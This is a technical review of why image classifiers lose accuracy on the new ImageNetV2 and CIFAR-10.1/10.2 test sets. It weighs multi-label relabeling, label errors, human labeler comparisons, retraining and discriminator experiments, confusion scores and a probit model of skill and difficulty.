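*From ImageNet to Image Classification* studied how giving each image only one label affects measured accuracy, using 10,000 original images, ten per class. The team took the five highest-ranked classes from each of ten classifiers and added the official label, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. Nine workers judged each possible label separately. Where another label looked plausible, nine workers then chose one label for every distinct object and identified the main object. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156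 images, or 21.6%. Top-1 accuracy was at least 10 points lower on these images for every classifier tested, but multi-label accuracy was about the same as on single-object images.

### New labels for both test sets

To compare multi-label accuracy on the two test sets, researchers need a list of valid classes for every image. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced such lists for the original set and called them Reassessed Labels, or ReaL. They collected suggestions from 19 models and had five experts label 256 images as a standard. They then narrowed the 19 models to six that together still suggested 97% of the classes the experts had found, with an average of 7.4 suggestions per image.

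Beyer and colleagues kept the official label without human review if all six models agreed with it, which was the case for 25,111 of the 50,000 images. For each of the other images, five raters judged the suggested labels, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the remaining 3,163 images, which had no valid label.

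The new labels also showed that classifiers had learned which of several valid classes ImageNet tends to use as the label. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the valid classes at random would match the official label on about 30% of these pictures, but two of the best models matched it on 71%. This skill raises top-1 accuracy without improving recognition. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of top-1 accuracy came with an extra 0.86 points of multi-label accuracy, compared with 0.51 in the stronger half. If the choice of official label among valid classes is slightly different in ImageNetV2, classifiers would lose some of this advantage there, even with the same share of multi-object images.

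Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relabeled ImageNetV2. For each image, they showed annotators the 20 classes ranked highest by a single model, EVA-02, which has a top-1 accuracy of about 90% on the original set. Annotators saw the classes in groups of five, with ten example pictures per class, and ticked every class they found in the image.

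Two people from a group of 14 judged each image. If they ticked exactly the same classes and these included the official label, the team accepted the result. Otherwise, one of five more experienced annotators reviewed the image, with the earlier choices already ticked, and made the final decision. This happened for 6,425 of the 10,000 images. In the final labels, 50.8% of the images had one valid class, 23.9% had two, 24.0% had more than two, and 1.3% had none. Top-1 accuracy was highest on images with one valid class and fell as the number of classes rose.

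### The drop under multi-label scoring

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, a later study led by Anzaku, combines the two sets of labels. Under the combined labels, about 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have several valid classes. The study tested 315 classifiers from a public collection: the 100 with the highest top-1 accuracy, and 215 drawn at random from the rest to cover different designs and training methods.

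| Measure | Drop across the 315 classifiers (points) | Classifiers with a drop below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 | 0 |
| Multi-label accuracy | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| ASMA | 0 to 6 | 4 |

ASMA (average subgroup multi-label accuracy) is the study's own measure. If an image has three valid classes, ASMA compares them with the classifier's three highest-ranked answers. It averages the scores separately for images with one valid class, two, three and so on, then takes the mean of these averages. This removes the effect of one test set having more multi-label images than another, but it gives the few images with many labels as much weight as the tens of thousands with one.

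The published formula for ASMA also cannot have produced the study's results. It counts how many of the 1,000 classes the classifier correctly marks as present or absent. Even if both answers for a two-class image were wrong, only four classes would be marked wrongly, and the score would be 99.6%. The study's scores are far lower, with a best value of 74.5% on one test. They probably come from a formula that covers only the valid and predicted classes, so the ASMA figures are hard to interpret.

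The 74.5% comes from PatchML, a set of artificial images that the team made by pasting two to nine cut-out objects onto a black background. Ordinary classifiers ranked many of the pasted objects near the top, even without a natural scene as context. This supports the idea that some of their "errors" on ordinary photographs are labels for other objects in the picture.

In the study's results, some classifiers still lose up to 11 points of multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the ASMA-type scores are lower there in most comparisons of images with the same number of valid classes. These results do not support the study's conclusion that classifiers do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. The study also notes that label counts do not fully explain the drop.

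### Whether the two sets of labels are comparable

The estimated share of images with several valid classes depends heavily on how researchers look for them:

| Labels | Test set | Images | Source of suggested classes | Several valid classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Original | 50,000 | Six models | 14.9% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | Original | 10,000 | Ten models | 21.6% |
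| Volkov and colleagues | Original | 50,000 | Models, as optional hints | 33.3% |
| Anzaku and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | One model, 20 classes per image | 47.9% |

The three estimates for the same original images range from 14.9% to 33.3%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their initial instructions, which asked annotators to label every object they could find. The team later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because the results depended on how hard each annotator had searched.

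Comparing Beyer and colleagues' labels for the original set with Anzaku and colleagues' labels for ImageNetV2 exaggerates the difference between the two sets. Half of the original images could not receive a second label because the six models had agreed on the official one, whereas people examined every ImageNetV2 image and had 20 classes to choose from.

The suggestions also affect the scores directly, because a classifier's prediction can count as correct only if some model had suggested that class. EVA-02's top prediction was always on the list for ImageNetV2, and those of other strong models probably were too. On the original images, a recent classifier may predict a valid class that none of the six older models suggested. This would lower its score on the original set but not on the new one, making the drop look smaller than it is. All ten models with the highest ASMA on PatchML had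 a multi-label drop below one point. Two of them belong to the EVA family, but the ten also include models from other families trained only on ImageNet, so a resemblance to EVA-02 cannot fully explain the small drops.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, show how much an outdated list of valid classes can matter. They started from the multi-label annotations that Shankar and colleagues had made for 20,000 original images using about 70 earlier models. By these labels, a newer model with three billion parameters had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% and made 676 mistakes. For 221 of these mistakes, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether it was valid. In 140 of the 221 cases, five reviewers accepted the newer model's answer or found that the official label was wrong. They confirmed the answer "taxi" for one image by recognising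 a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like.

After reviewing all the mistakes, they decided that 298 of the 676 (44%) were correct or unclear answers, or had a faulty label. Multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%. The 140 previously unjudged answers alone account for about 0.8 points. The loss could be larger with labels based on only six models. (The reviewers checked only apparent mistakes, so their review could raise the model's score but not lower it.)

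A fairer comparison would use the same procedure for both sets. Shankar and colleagues did this for 1,000 images from each set and found several valid classes in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of 4.4 points rather than 32. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0.3 to 8.5 points. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* objects that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 they used. But the difference in procedures seems more likely than a change of version to explain the gap between 4.4 and 32 points.

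If scoring against a single label lowers accuracy by about 10 points on images with several valid classes, a 32-point difference in the share of such images would lower overall accuracy by 3.2 points, and a 4.4-point difference would lower it by less than half a point. Both estimates could be too low, because half of the multi-label images in ImageNetV2 have at least three valid classes and the loss grows with the number of valid classes. Still, a greater share of multi-label images is unlikely to explain most of an 11.7-point drop.

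### Wrong labels

Estimates of wrong labels in the original set vary as much as estimates of multiple labels. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, no worker accepted the official label for 150 of the 10,000 images, and nobody chose it in the second task for another 119. These possible errors make up 2.7% of the sample. According to Beyer and colleagues' labels, the official label is wrong for 10% of the images that have any valid class. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an error rate of 5.83% from a study by Northcutt and colleagues. Luccioni and Rolnick, working with ecologists, found that 12% of the wild animal images were mislabeled.

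Volkov and colleagues found wrong labels on 12% of the images in the whole original set. This includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. The remaining 8.3% or so show an ImageNet class other than the official one.

Crowd workers miss many of these errors because they judge one class name at a time. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, workers accepted another class at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. Even when they saw only one object, they sometimes accepted up to ten names for it.

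There is little evidence that wrong labels are more common or more costly in ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues reviewed the new images by hand, which should have removed many obvious errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. They reached this number by selecting images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On the original set, these shared answers disagreed with the corrected labels 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, they disagreed with the official labels for 11.15% of 6,801 images. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels:

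(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436

They call 436 a lower bound, but it could be too high. The corrected labels allow several valid classes per image, while ImageNetV2 has only one official label, so some of the 436 labels may be correct but incomplete. The models may also share more mistakes on ImageNetV2 because its images are harder. Most importantly, the calculation compares ImageNetV2 with the corrected original labels, so it cannot show that ImageNetV2 has more errors than the uncorrected ones. The estimated error rate of 4.4% (436 of 10,000 images) is well below the 12% that the same team found in the original set.

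The team applied the method to other test sets with ImageNet classes. They estimated at least 2,861 errors among the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 436 among 18,574 photographs in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions.

Even if both test sets have the same rate of wrong labels, those labels could lower accuracy more on the new set. Models trained on ImageNet learn some of its labeling errors. For example, its "tiger cat" class contains striped house cats, wild oncillas and tigers. When Volkov and colleagues switched from the original to the corrected labels, the accuracy of EVA-02 rose by only 0.05 points, while that of general-purpose models that process both text and images rose by 5 to 6. Under the original labels, EVA-02 had apparently gained about as much credit by matching wrong labels as it had lost by giving correct answers that were marked wrong. If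 ImageNetV2's creators corrected such errors in their own images, classifiers would gain less from having learned them. No study has measured the size of this effect.

Label problems also do not explain all of classifiers' mistakes. Of the 378 mistakes that remained after the review by Vasudevan and colleagues, about 41% were major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes. In one, the model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. On ImageNetV2, 41.5% of the same model's remaining mistakes were major, though the percentages are consistent with a total of as few as 53 mistakes. The kinds of mistakes were also similar, and confusions between similar classes were the most common on both sets.

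### Counting the same points twice

A small example shows how the matching bias and the label problems can overlap. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the original images. In the new set, 90% of the images are just like the original ones, but the other 10% are ambiguous pictures that few workers accept. The classifier matches the official label on only 40% of the ambiguous pictures, though it names a valid class on 80% of them. Its top-1 accuracy on the new set is

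0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 40% = 76%

Reweighting by selection frequency would remove the whole 4-point drop by removing the ambiguous images. Multi-label scoring would also remove the whole drop, by accepting the classifier's other valid answers. Adding the two results would count the same drop twice, giving 8 points instead of 4.

The overlap is probably largest for wrong or doubtful labels, but it may be small for images that clearly show several objects. The instructions tell workers to ignore other objects. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, workers readily accepted pictures as "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) even when they considered a military uniform the main object. Correcting for selection frequency would not remove the effect of such images, so they could account for part of the remaining 3.6 points.

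To measure the overlap, researchers would need both kinds of information about the same images. They could mix original and new images, hide which set each came from, and collect many yes-or-no votes on the official label as well as a full list of valid classes. The suggested classes would have to come from the same models for both sets, including recent ones. The team could then calculate the drop four times: with and without reweighting by selection frequency, each under top-1 and multi-label scoring. The overlap is

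overlap = points removed by reweighting + points removed by multi-label scoring − points removed by both together

In the invented example, this is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 points.

Much of the data already exists, including the votes that Engstrom and colleagues collected and multi-label annotations for both sets. The main gap is a set of original images labeled by the same procedure as ImageNetV2. A sample of 2,000 images from each set would be enough to measure the difference in the share of images with several correct labels to within about three percentage points. Automated labeling might make a larger comparison practical. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (2026) describes a system that finds and labels separate objects in ImageNet pictures, and compares its labels with those of Beyer and colleagues. Running such a system on both test sets would label them by the same procedure, but people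 would still have to check whether it makes more errors on one set than the other.

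## Whether a new test set is harder or only different

Accuracy also drops on the new CIFAR-10 test set, by about 8 points for ordinary networks. The matching bias cannot be the cause there, because two members of the team chose the images by eye, without crowd votes. The images they chose are either harder to classify or different from the ones the networks learned from.

### What each explanation predicts

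A classifier that learns to recognise trucks from photographs in which most trucks are red may lose accuracy on both blurred photographs of red trucks and sharp photographs of blue ones. The blurred photographs are harder, because they contain less information about the object and a classifier would do worse on them whatever its training. The photographs of blue trucks are only different, because a classifier that had seen enough blue trucks would recognise them as well as red ones.

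To separate the two effects, write A(T, E) for the accuracy of a network that learns from images of distribution T and faces test images from distribution E. As before, D is the original distribution and D′ the new one. Leaving overfitting aside, the accuracy drop is

A(D, D) − A(D, D′) = [A(D, D) − A(D′, D′)] + [A(D′, D′) − A(D, D′)]

A second network of the same design, trained on images like those in the new test set, can help show whether that test set is harder or only different. When each network is tested on the kind of images it learned from, the gap between their scores measures the difference in difficulty. Suppose the first network scores 93% on the original test set and 85% on the new one. If the second network scores 86% on the new test set, difficulty accounts for 7 of the 8 points lost, and the other point is what a network gains by learning from images like the new ones. If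 the second network scores 92%, difficulty accounts for only 1 point. The comparison is fair only if both training sets are the same size, and the result may depend on the type of network.

| Experiment | If the new images are harder | If they are only different |
|---|---|---|
| Train on new images, test on new images | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers |
| Train on new images, test on original images | Accuracy is higher than on the new images | Accuracy is lower than on the new images |
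| Test people on both sets | People may also do worse | People do about equally well |

The experiments can give conflicting results. Some images may be easy for people but harder for networks, which still misclassify them after training on many similar ones.

### Students and the hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues checked the new CIFAR-10 images that all their classifiers got wrong and found every one valid and recognisable. Because they had chosen those images themselves, they also tested nine graduate students from three research groups. The researchers ranked the images in each test set by how many classifiers got them wrong and kept roughly the hardest 5%, which gave 500 original images and 115 new ones. The students saw these in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and sorted them into the ten classes.

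The students averaged 77.2% on the original images and 78.0% on the new ones, a gain of 0.8 points. Four did better on the original images and five on the new ones, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 5. Recht and colleagues take this as a sign that the new images are harder only for the models, though they call the study preliminary.

With 115 images, the 95% interval for one student's accuracy extends about 8 points either way. Testing nine students averages out differences between them, but they all saw the same 115 images, so an unlucky selection would have affected them all. The true average could easily be a few points higher or lower.

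The experiment also compares only the hardest images in each set, so it misses much of the drop in accuracy. ResNet-110 misclassifies 6.5% of the original images and 14.8% of the new ones. The students saw fewer than 6% of the new images, so more than half of the network's errors on the new set must be on images they never saw. The new set might contain many more images that are moderately hard for both people and networks, and this experiment would not reveal it.

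### Trained labelers on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from each full test set. The accuracy of their five labelers, all members of the research team, hardly changed on ImageNetV2.

To score everyone fairly, three of the labelers had first reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 classifiers gave on about 40,000 images, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. All five labelers then trained on 3,000 original images and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. They also asked a dog competition judge for help with breeds. After the test, they reviewed the labelers' own answers, mixed with classifiers' answers so that nobody could tell whose they were judging.

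Three of the five labelers were reviewers who had already seen the test images, so the team waited six months before the labelers began training. Labelers D and E had never seen the images, and their results changed by about as much as the reviewers' did. None of the five trained on ImageNetV2. If familiarity with the original photographs had helped them, they should have lost accuracy on the new photographs.

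Multi-label accuracy, in percent:

| | All images, original | All images, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeler A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeler B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeler C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
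| Labeler D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeler E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

"Objects only" covers the 590 classes of inanimate things. The classifiers date from 2020 or earlier. Vasudevan and colleagues report that by 2022 the best models scored above 97% on the original images, about the same as the best labeler.

Shankar and colleagues take the labelers' results as proof that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets. The labelers' own accuracy could still have dropped slightly, since the interval around each labeler's difference extends about 1.5 to 2.5 points either way. But they recognised nearly all of the new images, so those images must contain the information needed to classify them.

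### Why equal human accuracy does not mean equal difficulty

When people make very few errors, even a large proportional rise in their error rate lowers their accuracy only slightly. On objects, the five labelers were wrong on an average of 1.6% of the original images and 2.1% of the new ones, or roughly nine and twelve errors per labeler in samples of about 590 images each. Their error rate rose by about 30%, compared with 55% for ResNet-50 and more than 100% for FixRes. With so few human errors, a proportional rise as large as ResNet-50's remains possible, though a doubling looks unlikely.

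Labeler A, like the others, was close to this ceiling on objects, where the quality of the photograph probably matters more than it does on animals. Across all the original images, A made errors on 8.1%. If that rate had risen by the same proportion as ResNet-50's, A would have lost 4.4 points, but A lost only 0.8. However, most of A's errors were on animals and came from a lack of knowledge. Harder photographs would not add many such errors, because someone who cannot name a terrier's breed from a sharp photograph does little worse with a blurred one.

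People and classifiers also find different images difficult. All five labelers misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of them from object classes. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. The new test set could therefore contain more images that confuse classifiers without having more that confuse people.

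When people are equally accurate on the old and new test sets, the networks' lower accuracy on the new one has two possible explanations. The new photographs may be unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, while people have seen such objects all their lives. Or the photographs may be hard for networks even after training on similar images. Researchers can find out which is right by retraining networks on such images, but not by testing people.

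### Retraining with a thousand new images

Recht and colleagues tried this on a small scale with CIFAR-10. They added about 1,000 images from the new test set, the same number from each class, to the 50,000 training images. They then retrained a VGG network and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so new images. It scored 85.1% and 85.4% on two different random splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. At best, retraining recovered half a percentage point of a drop of about eight points.

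If retraining does little to improve accuracy on the new test set, there are two possible explanations. There may be no large shift between the two sets, so retraining has little to correct, or the network may be unable to learn the new distribution. Neither explanation fits the idea that the new images are merely different and easy to learn.

A third possibility is that 1,000 images were too few. They made up 2% of the enlarged training set, so the network still learned almost entirely from the original images. The scores are also imprecise, with an interval of 2.2 points either way, because the test set has only about 1,000 images. Chance in training affects them too. The same type of network scored 85.3% on the new test set in the main experiment, and Recht and colleagues attribute the difference from 84.9% to the random starting weights. The gains of 0.2 and 0.5 points are about the same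 size as this difference. The experiment makes it unlikely that a small sample of new images can recover the lost accuracy, but it does not show whether 50,000 could.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a training set nearly ten times the size of CIFAR-10's, which was easy to collect because nobody had to check the images. It was made by taking Tiny Images pictures filed under the same keywords and removing any that resembled the new test images. This set is of limited use for deciding whether the new test images are harder or only different, because it skips the step in which people choose the images. That step is the most likely source of a difference between the original and new test sets, since both come from the same keywords in nearly the same proportions.

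### A network that tries to tell the two sets apart

Recht and colleagues also trained networks, called discriminators, to recognise which test set an image came from. They trained the discriminators on 1,600 images from each set and tested them on another 400 from each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy with random starting weights (%) | Accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 (%) |
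|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 50.3 | 53.1 |

The interval around the best result runs from 49.6% to 56.6%, so even this network may have been guessing. It is tempting to conclude that the two sets come from practically the same distribution. But an accuracy drop of 8 points requires only a small difference between the sets, as a simple rule shows. Take an ordinary classifier and an image with its class label. If the classifier is right, guess that the image is from the original set, and if it is wrong, guess that the image is new. With equal numbers of images from both sets, and with A and A′ for the classifier's accuracy on the original and new images, the rule is right for a share of

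½ × A + ½ × (1 − A′) = ½ + ½ × (A − A′)

The term A − A′ is the accuracy drop. ResNet-110 loses 8.3 points on the new test set, so the rule would be right 54.2% of the time. The smallest random-features model loses 15.4 points, so the rule would be right 57.7% of the time.

The trained discriminators did no better than this rule, but their task was harder because they were not given the class labels. The results rule out an obvious difference, such as a change in colour or sharpness across most of the new images, since a network could probably learn that from 3,200 examples. They do not rule out a difference just large enough to lower accuracy by 8 points, because the 54.2% it requires lies well inside the interval. They also do not favour either explanation, since a larger share of hard images would also be a difference between the sets.

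Recht and colleagues found one difference in composition. Their choice of keywords had left out some ships, so ships made up 8% of the new test set instead of 10%. They built a second version with 200 images in each class. Weaker models gained about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on it, and the best model's accuracy drop did not change.

### A second copy of CIFAR-10

A better retraining experiment needs thousands of new images that people selected by the original rules. Lu and colleagues built such a collection, CIFAR-10.2, in 2020. (The test set of Recht and colleagues is CIFAR-10.1.) According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Lu's team closely followed the original procedure and again took the images from Tiny Images, but used different annotators from those of CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.2 has 12,000 images, with a suggested split into 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

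When a new test set comes with its own training set, researchers can measure every term in the equation for difficulty and mismatch. For example, they could train one network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an identical network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10.2 training images, then test both on each test set. Training the first network on all of CIFAR-10's training images would make the comparison unfair, because there are five times as many and more data usually raises accuracy. If CIFAR-10.2 is harder, both networks should do worse on it. If it is only different, each network should do better on the test set that matches its training data.

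For a ten-point drop, 2,000 test images are enough to see which pattern holds. They are too few to divide the drop precisely between causes, because the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 80% is about 1.8 points either way.

CIFAR-10.2 is also a check on the annotators. If the drop on CIFAR-10.1 came from the peculiar taste of the two researchers who chose its images, other annotators should have produced a test set without it. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tested the same networks on both copies. The networks scored 83% on the original test set, 71% on CIFAR-10.1 and 69% on CIFAR-10.2. (They did not train on altered copies of the images, a standard way of raising accuracy, so these scores are lower than those in the first study.)

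Two sets of annotators produced drops of 12 and 14 points, and a two-point gap between test sets of about 2,000 images could be chance. The drops probably come from something that both copies share, or something peculiar to the original. For example, the original annotators had first choice of the images in Tiny Images and may have taken the clearest ones. Recht and colleagues kept their test set small to limit this effect, and they had to go through every remaining picture for only one keyword, "alley cat". A severe shortage of good images is therefore unlikely, but the remaining images could still have been slightly worse on average. The two copies are also not entirely independent, because Ludwig Schmidt worked on both.

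### Scoring the difficulty of single images

The experiments so far compare whole test sets. Şimşek and colleagues instead give each image a "confusion score", which measures how uncertain a group of networks is about it. The networks are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training images.

For each image, every network gives a probability for each of the ten classes. Let pⱼ be the average probability of class j across the networks after a given number of epochs (passes through the training data). The entropy of these averages is

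s = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

The entropy is 0 if all the networks are certain of the same class, and log 10, or about 2.3, if all ten classes are equally likely. If the networks are divided evenly between "cat" and "dog", it is log 2, or about 0.69. An image's entropy fluctuates a lot during training, so its confusion score is the average over all epochs. The score does not use the image's label.

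| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy after 100 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57 |

CINIC-10 is a larger set in the same format as CIFAR-10. It adds pictures from ImageNet, which have a different source and different annotators.

The copies contain fewer low-scoring images than the original, and the ResNets' error rates on such images are nearly the same in both. Most of the extra errors are on high-scoring images, including grey-scale pictures, objects in odd colours or on unusual backgrounds, and airplanes with no visible wings or tail.

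A modest number of such images is enough to cause a large drop. In a preliminary analysis, Şimşek and colleagues suggest that accuracy on images with score s is roughly

10^(α − 1) × e^(−αs)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more capable networks. At the maximum score of log 10, the formula gives 10% for every α, which is the accuracy of guessing. For α = 1, it gives 100% at a score of 0 and 22% at a score of 1.5. If 13% of the images in a test set moved from a score of 0 to 1.5, the mean score would rise by about 0.2, as it does between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy would fall by 0.13 × (100 − 22), or about 10 points. The real change is spread over many scores, but the observed drop of 12 points is of the same order.

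### Predicting the drop from the scores

Şimşek and colleagues used the scores to predict accuracy on a new test set without its labels. They divided the range of scores into 40 bins, measured a network's accuracy on the original images in each bin, and averaged these accuracies, weighting each bin by its share of the new images. The calculation resembles reweighting ImageNetV2 by selection frequency, and it relies on a similar assumption, that images with the same score are equally hard in both sets.

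Across about 400 networks, from simple ones with no special structure for images to ResNets, the predictions matched the actual results best on CIFAR-10.1 and worst on CINIC-10. A larger share of confusing images therefore seems to account for much of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

However, the quality of the prediction depends on when in training one measures the entropy. Predictions were too low with entropies from the first few epochs, too high with those from late in training, and best with those from epoch 5. Şimşek and colleagues suggest that networks stop learning general features around then and begin to memorise individual images. But they identified the best epoch by comparing the predictions with the true accuracies, so some of the agreement may come from that choice. To predict accuracy on an unlabeled test set, one would have to choose the epoch in advance.

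The method also misses errors that the networks make with confidence. The networks tend to classify an airplane above the sea as a ship, a dog with pointed ears as a cat, and a bird with spread wings against a blue sky as an airplane. In each case they have all learned the same shortcut from the training images, so they agree and the confusion score is low. Wrong labels cause the same problem, because the networks may agree on the right answer and still have it counted as an error. Şimşek and colleagues blame wrong labels for the poor predictions on CINIC-10. They expect similar trouble for a method by Jiang and colleagues, which estimates a network's error rate from how often two separately trained copies disagree.

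The score's main limitation in telling harder images from different ones is that it comes from networks trained on the original images. If those networks were trained only on red trucks, a sharp photograph of a blue truck might get a high score just because it is unfamiliar. Şimşek and colleagues intend the score to depend on the training data, which helps in predicting accuracy. But a higher mean score on CIFAR-10.1 does not show that its images would be hard for networks trained on other data. One could test this by training a second group of networks on CIFAR-10.2 and scoring the same images again. Scores should fall for images that were only unfamiliar and stay high for those that are hard in themselves.

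## What the trend across many models says about the cause

Researchers can also look for the cause of the drop without retraining any networks, by comparing how much accuracy different models lose. Any mixture of causes can produce a single model's drop, but different causes can produce different patterns across many models. If a new test set's only fault is that 5% of its labels are wrong, and no model ever matches a wrong label, then every model keeps 95% of its original accuracy. A model at 90% loses 4.5 points, and a model at 60% loses 3. If the new images are harder instead, the best models usually lose the least.

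Recht and colleagues found the linear trend and this second pattern on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. They also described a simple mathematical model in which harder images alone produce both.

### A model of skill and difficulty

In this model, every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. A classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) that lies below x. This probability is 50% when the image's difficulty equals the classifier's skill, and 84% when the difficulty is one unit below it.

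Suppose the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all images. To calculate it, let Z be a random number from a standard normal distribution. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is at most s − τ, which is the same as the probability that τ + Z is at most s. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and here it has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. So

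accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit transform is the inverse of Φ. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Applying it to both sides gives

probit(accuracy) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

Now take the same classifier on an original test set with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and on a new one with μ₂ and σ₂². Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

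probit(new accuracy) = u × probit(original accuracy) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

The skill s has dropped out, so classifiers of every skill lie on the same line.

For example, let both variances be 1 and let the mean difficulty rise by 0.5. Then u is 1 and v is −0.5/√2, or about −0.354. A model with 76% original accuracy has a probit of 0.706. Subtracting 0.354 leaves 0.353, or about 64% accuracy. For a model with 90% original accuracy, the probit falls from 1.282 to 0.928, or about 82% accuracy. The weaker model loses 12 points and the stronger one 8, although the images have become harder by the same amount for both and neither model has overfitted.

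Changing the spread of difficulties has a different effect. If the mean stays the same and the variance rises from 1 to 2, v is 0 and u is about 0.82. A model with 50% accuracy then loses nothing, one with 76% loses about 4 points, and one with 90% loses about 5, so harder images do not always favour the better model.

The last column below is the probit of each classifier's accuracy on the original test set minus the probit of its accuracy on the new one, calculated from the scores that Recht and colleagues report.

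| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 0.50 |
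| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the drop shrinks from 15.4 points to 2.9, but in probits it hardly changes. The steep slope of 1.69 is therefore roughly what a uniform rise in difficulty would produce. The best CIFAR-10 model, which seems the most robust of all because it loses only 2.9 points, actually loses more in probits than any of the ImageNet models. (With only 2,000 new images, its value is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.)

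Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and not the true explanation. They chose normal distributions to make the calculation easy, and other smooth distributions would give similar lines. The model also assigns each image one difficulty for all classifiers, so it cannot represent an image that is hard for one classifier and easy for another.

### How widely the linear trend holds

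Both Taori and colleagues and *Accuracy on the Line* checked whether the trend occurs outside copied test sets. *Accuracy on the Line* covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to recent neural networks. Some of its results are below. R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for, after a probit transform of both accuracies.

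| Original test data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from other camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
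| Wildlife photos | Photos from other camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Networks stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line when the team changed their size or settings, stopped their training early, or trained them on as little as 1% of the images. More data from the same source raised a network's accuracy on both test sets together, along the same line.

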